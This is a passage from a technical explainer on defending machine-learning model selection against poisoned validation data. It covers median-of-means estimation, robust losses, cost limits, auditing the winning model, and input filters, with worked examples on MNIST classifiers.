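With 1,000 examples in 25 blocks of 40, twelve poisoned examples can affect at most twelve blocks, leaving at least 13 clean. The median of the block averages therefore stays within the range of the clean ones, even if the poisoned examples have enormous losses. A thirteenth poisoned example could remove that protection. De Juan and Mazuelas (2025), in *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination*, prove error bounds that hold when an attacker inspects the data before choosing what to alter. Their bounds also require more than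 twice as many blocks as altered examples.

The attacker can still move the result within that range. Suppose A's average log loss is 0.05 lower than B's, and the difference varies from image to image with a standard deviation of 0.5. A single block's average difference then has a standard deviation of 0.08, which is larger than A's lead. In the block where A does worst, B would typically be ahead by about 0.1, and twelve well-placed examples can pull the median down to that block's average. De Juan and Mazuelas show that if the poisoning rate stays the same, some error remains however much data is added. For losses with finite variance, that error grows in proportion to the square root of the rate.

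Even without an attack, the median is less precise than the plain average, with a standard error of about 0.020 in this example compared with 0.016. Smaller blocks tolerate more poison, but each block's average is noisier. They also hide rare failures. If a candidate makes a disastrous mistake on 1% of images, two thirds of the 40-image blocks contain no such mistake, so the median does not reflect it.

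Median-of-means is useful for log loss but can backfire with accuracy. A's lead of 20 images might be spread over the 25 blocks so that B is ahead in six, the two are tied in five, A is ahead by one image in six, and A is ahead by more in eight. An attacker could then put B ahead in 13 blocks by changing only seven labels, one in each tied block and one in each of two blocks where A leads by one. Reversing the plain average would take eleven. The attacker has to know the blocks to do this, so the developer should draw them at random after finalizing the data. Random blocks also waste some poisoned examples, because several can land in the same block. On average, it takes about 18 poisoned examples to reach 13 of 25 blocks.

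The theorem that Kwon and colleagues prove is more cautious than the majority argument. It requires at least three blocks for every bad example, so 25 blocks cover only eight. It is also stated for regression with squared error, not for classification. With $K$ candidates and $V$ blocks, the guarantee holds with a probability of at least

$$1 - K^2 e^{-V/48}.$$

This value is below zero with fewer than 67 blocks for two candidates, and with fewer than 499 blocks for 180 candidates. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for the 25-block example.

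The experiment used 1,000 data points, 40 blocks and the Lasso, a form of linear regression that ignores most input features. Seven hyperparameter values and 24 training subsets gave 168 candidate models. The method selected a model as good as the best candidate with up to 48 outliers, although the theorem covers only 13. But half of these outliers were ordinary data with noisier answers and the other half imitated hardware faults, whereas an attacker would choose examples that favour a particular candidate.

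Median-of-means would be a poor defence at the poisoning rates in the MOSHI experiments. The lowest rate was 10%, or 100 examples in 1,000. To handle that many, the method would need more than 200 blocks of fewer than five examples each. The theorem's conditions allow at most one bad example in 24. The method suits a developer who is worried about a handful of extreme examples rather than a largely fake validation set.

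Statisticians studied the accidental version of this problem long before MOSHI. Arlot and Celisse cite a 1984 result by Härdle that ordinary cross-validation fails in regression when the data contains outliers and the loss isn't robust. Later work by Ronchetti and colleagues and by Leung used losses that grow more slowly, such as absolute error. This makes selection harder to steer with a corrupted label. If two models predict 3 and 5, their absolute errors on one example differ by at most 2, even if an attacker changes the correct answer to a million, while their squared errors would differ by about four million. But an attacker who can also choose the input can look for one where the models' predictions are far apart.

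*Robust Model Selection with Application in Single-Cell Multiomics Data* (Cai, 2023) compares models without using the size of the gaps between their losses. It pairs each of a candidate's losses with each of a rival's and scores the candidate by the share of pairs in which its loss is lower. With 1,000 examples there are a million pairs, and altering one example affects about 2,000 of them, so the score moves by at most 0.2 percentage points. The method was designed for data with extreme values, not for attacks, and it also overlooks rare but very large losses. It outputs a set of models that, given enough data, contains the best one with a chosen probability. The developer then picks from that set by another criterion, such as cost.

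### Make cost part of the choice

A developer who cares about speed or energy use should measure both for every candidate and, before looking at the validation scores, exclude models that are too slow or use too much energy by limits fixed in advance. Poisoned labels don't affect these measurements. The attacker can still promote the slowest model that meets the limits, so they should reflect what the application needs.

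The inputs used for these measurements also have to be trustworthy. An attacker who controls the validation set could add inputs like those in the "sponge" attacks from section 3 to make an efficient candidate look slow. Timing the candidates on a separate sample of ordinary inputs avoids this.

Even a fairly loose latency limit might have excluded the slow classifier that MOSHI promoted on the full MNIST grid. An energy limit would have had to be tight to exclude it, because it used only 24% more simulated energy than the model that would have been selected without the attack.

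To choose among candidates that all meet the limits, the developer can decide in advance to take the fastest one within, say, one percentage point of the best score. In section 2, two changed labels were enough to put the slow classifier C ahead of A. Under this rule, A stays selected until C leads it by more than ten images, which takes seven changed labels. With a margin of two points, it takes twelve.

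The same rule makes it easier for an attacker to get a faster but less accurate model selected. If B is faster than A, the attacker only has to cut A's lead from 20 images to ten, which takes five changed labels instead of the eleven needed to overturn it. In general, a margin of $m$ raises the limit on lost accuracy from $2\eta$ to $2\eta + m$. A margin close to the sampling noise, which is 0.9 points for A and B, is a reasonable compromise because the developer gives up little real accuracy and avoids choosing a slower model over a difference that may be luck.

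### Audit the winner

After choosing a winner, the developer can count the fewest validation examples whose removal would make a rival win. This requires saving every candidate's loss on every example, or 180,000 numbers for 180 candidates and 1,000 images. For each close rival, the developer sorts the examples by how much they favour the winner over that rival, then removes them from the top until the rival wins. Removing examples doesn't change the candidates, and their losses simply add up, so the count is exact for each pair, whereas the vote-removal method from section 7 needs an approximation.

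In the log-loss example from section 2, four added images put B ahead of A by a total of 2.5. Each contributes 13.1 to that lead, so removing any one of them puts A back ahead. The count is therefore one, and the poisoned images are likely to be at or near the top of the list.

If the developer selects models by accuracy, they should inspect every image where the winner's prediction matches the label and the rival's doesn't. After the attack that changes eleven labels, there are 41 such images, including all eleven with changed labels. Inspectors as accurate as those in section 5 would still find about ten of the eleven, but would wrongly flag only about three other images instead of 90.

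A low count doesn't prove an attack, because two models can also nearly tie on an untampered set. An attack can also leave a high count. If the attacker changes 20 labels instead of 11, B leads by 20 images, the same lead A had before the attack. If the attacker has replaced the whole set, the count is no evidence either way.

A developer who records the source of each validation example can check the selection by leaving out all the examples from one source at a time and ranking the candidates again. If one contractor supplied 30 of the 1,000 images and the winner changes without them, the choice depends on trusting that contractor. The check works however many of the 30 are poisoned, and it requires no new training. It fails if the attacker controls several sources or if the records are wrong.

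As a last check, the developer can repeat the comparison on fresh data, with the closest rivals included. A second download from the same repository isn't fresh, since it would contain the same poison. On 1,000 new images from a clean source, A would almost certainly beat B again. Smaller differences take more images to confirm. If two models disagree as often as A and B do but differ by only half a point, the developer needs about 12,800 images before the difference is twice its standard error. It is usually more sensible to call that a tie and choose the cheaper model. If the developer uses the fresh data to choose a new winner, they need another fresh set to estimate that model's accuracy fairly.

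### Input filters

Petrucci and colleagues suggest filters such as MagNet, which have to be trained on ordinary inputs. A developer could use the training set, which MOSHI does not poison.

They expect more realistic samples to get through, which is plausible because an attacker who knows the filter can train the generator to pass it. But they also believe that realistic samples are generally less persuasive. If so, a filter would force the attacker to use weaker samples, and more of them. Nobody has measured this trade-off.

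A filter that looks only at images would miss the eleven changed labels in section 2, because they are attached to genuine digits that look normal. The candidates could be used to check labels by flagging examples where nearly all of them confidently predict a different label from the one given. This would also flag some genuine but difficult examples, so a person should review them before anyone deletes them.

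*Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) tests four filters against an attack on training data, using MNIST and CIFAR-10, and shows how much a filter's performance can depend on its threshold. One filter, which measures how close each example is to its neighbours, classified every sample correctly when its threshold was between about 3 and 5, but performed much worse below 3. The researchers found this range in experiments where they knew which samples were poisoned. A developer checking a suspicious validation set wouldn't know that.

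Strict thresholds also remove genuine data. A filter that wrongly rejects 1% of clean images would discard about ten of 1,000, probably the most unusual ones. Good candidates may differ on exactly those images. The developer should therefore score the candidates both with and without the rejected images, and look closely if the winner changes.
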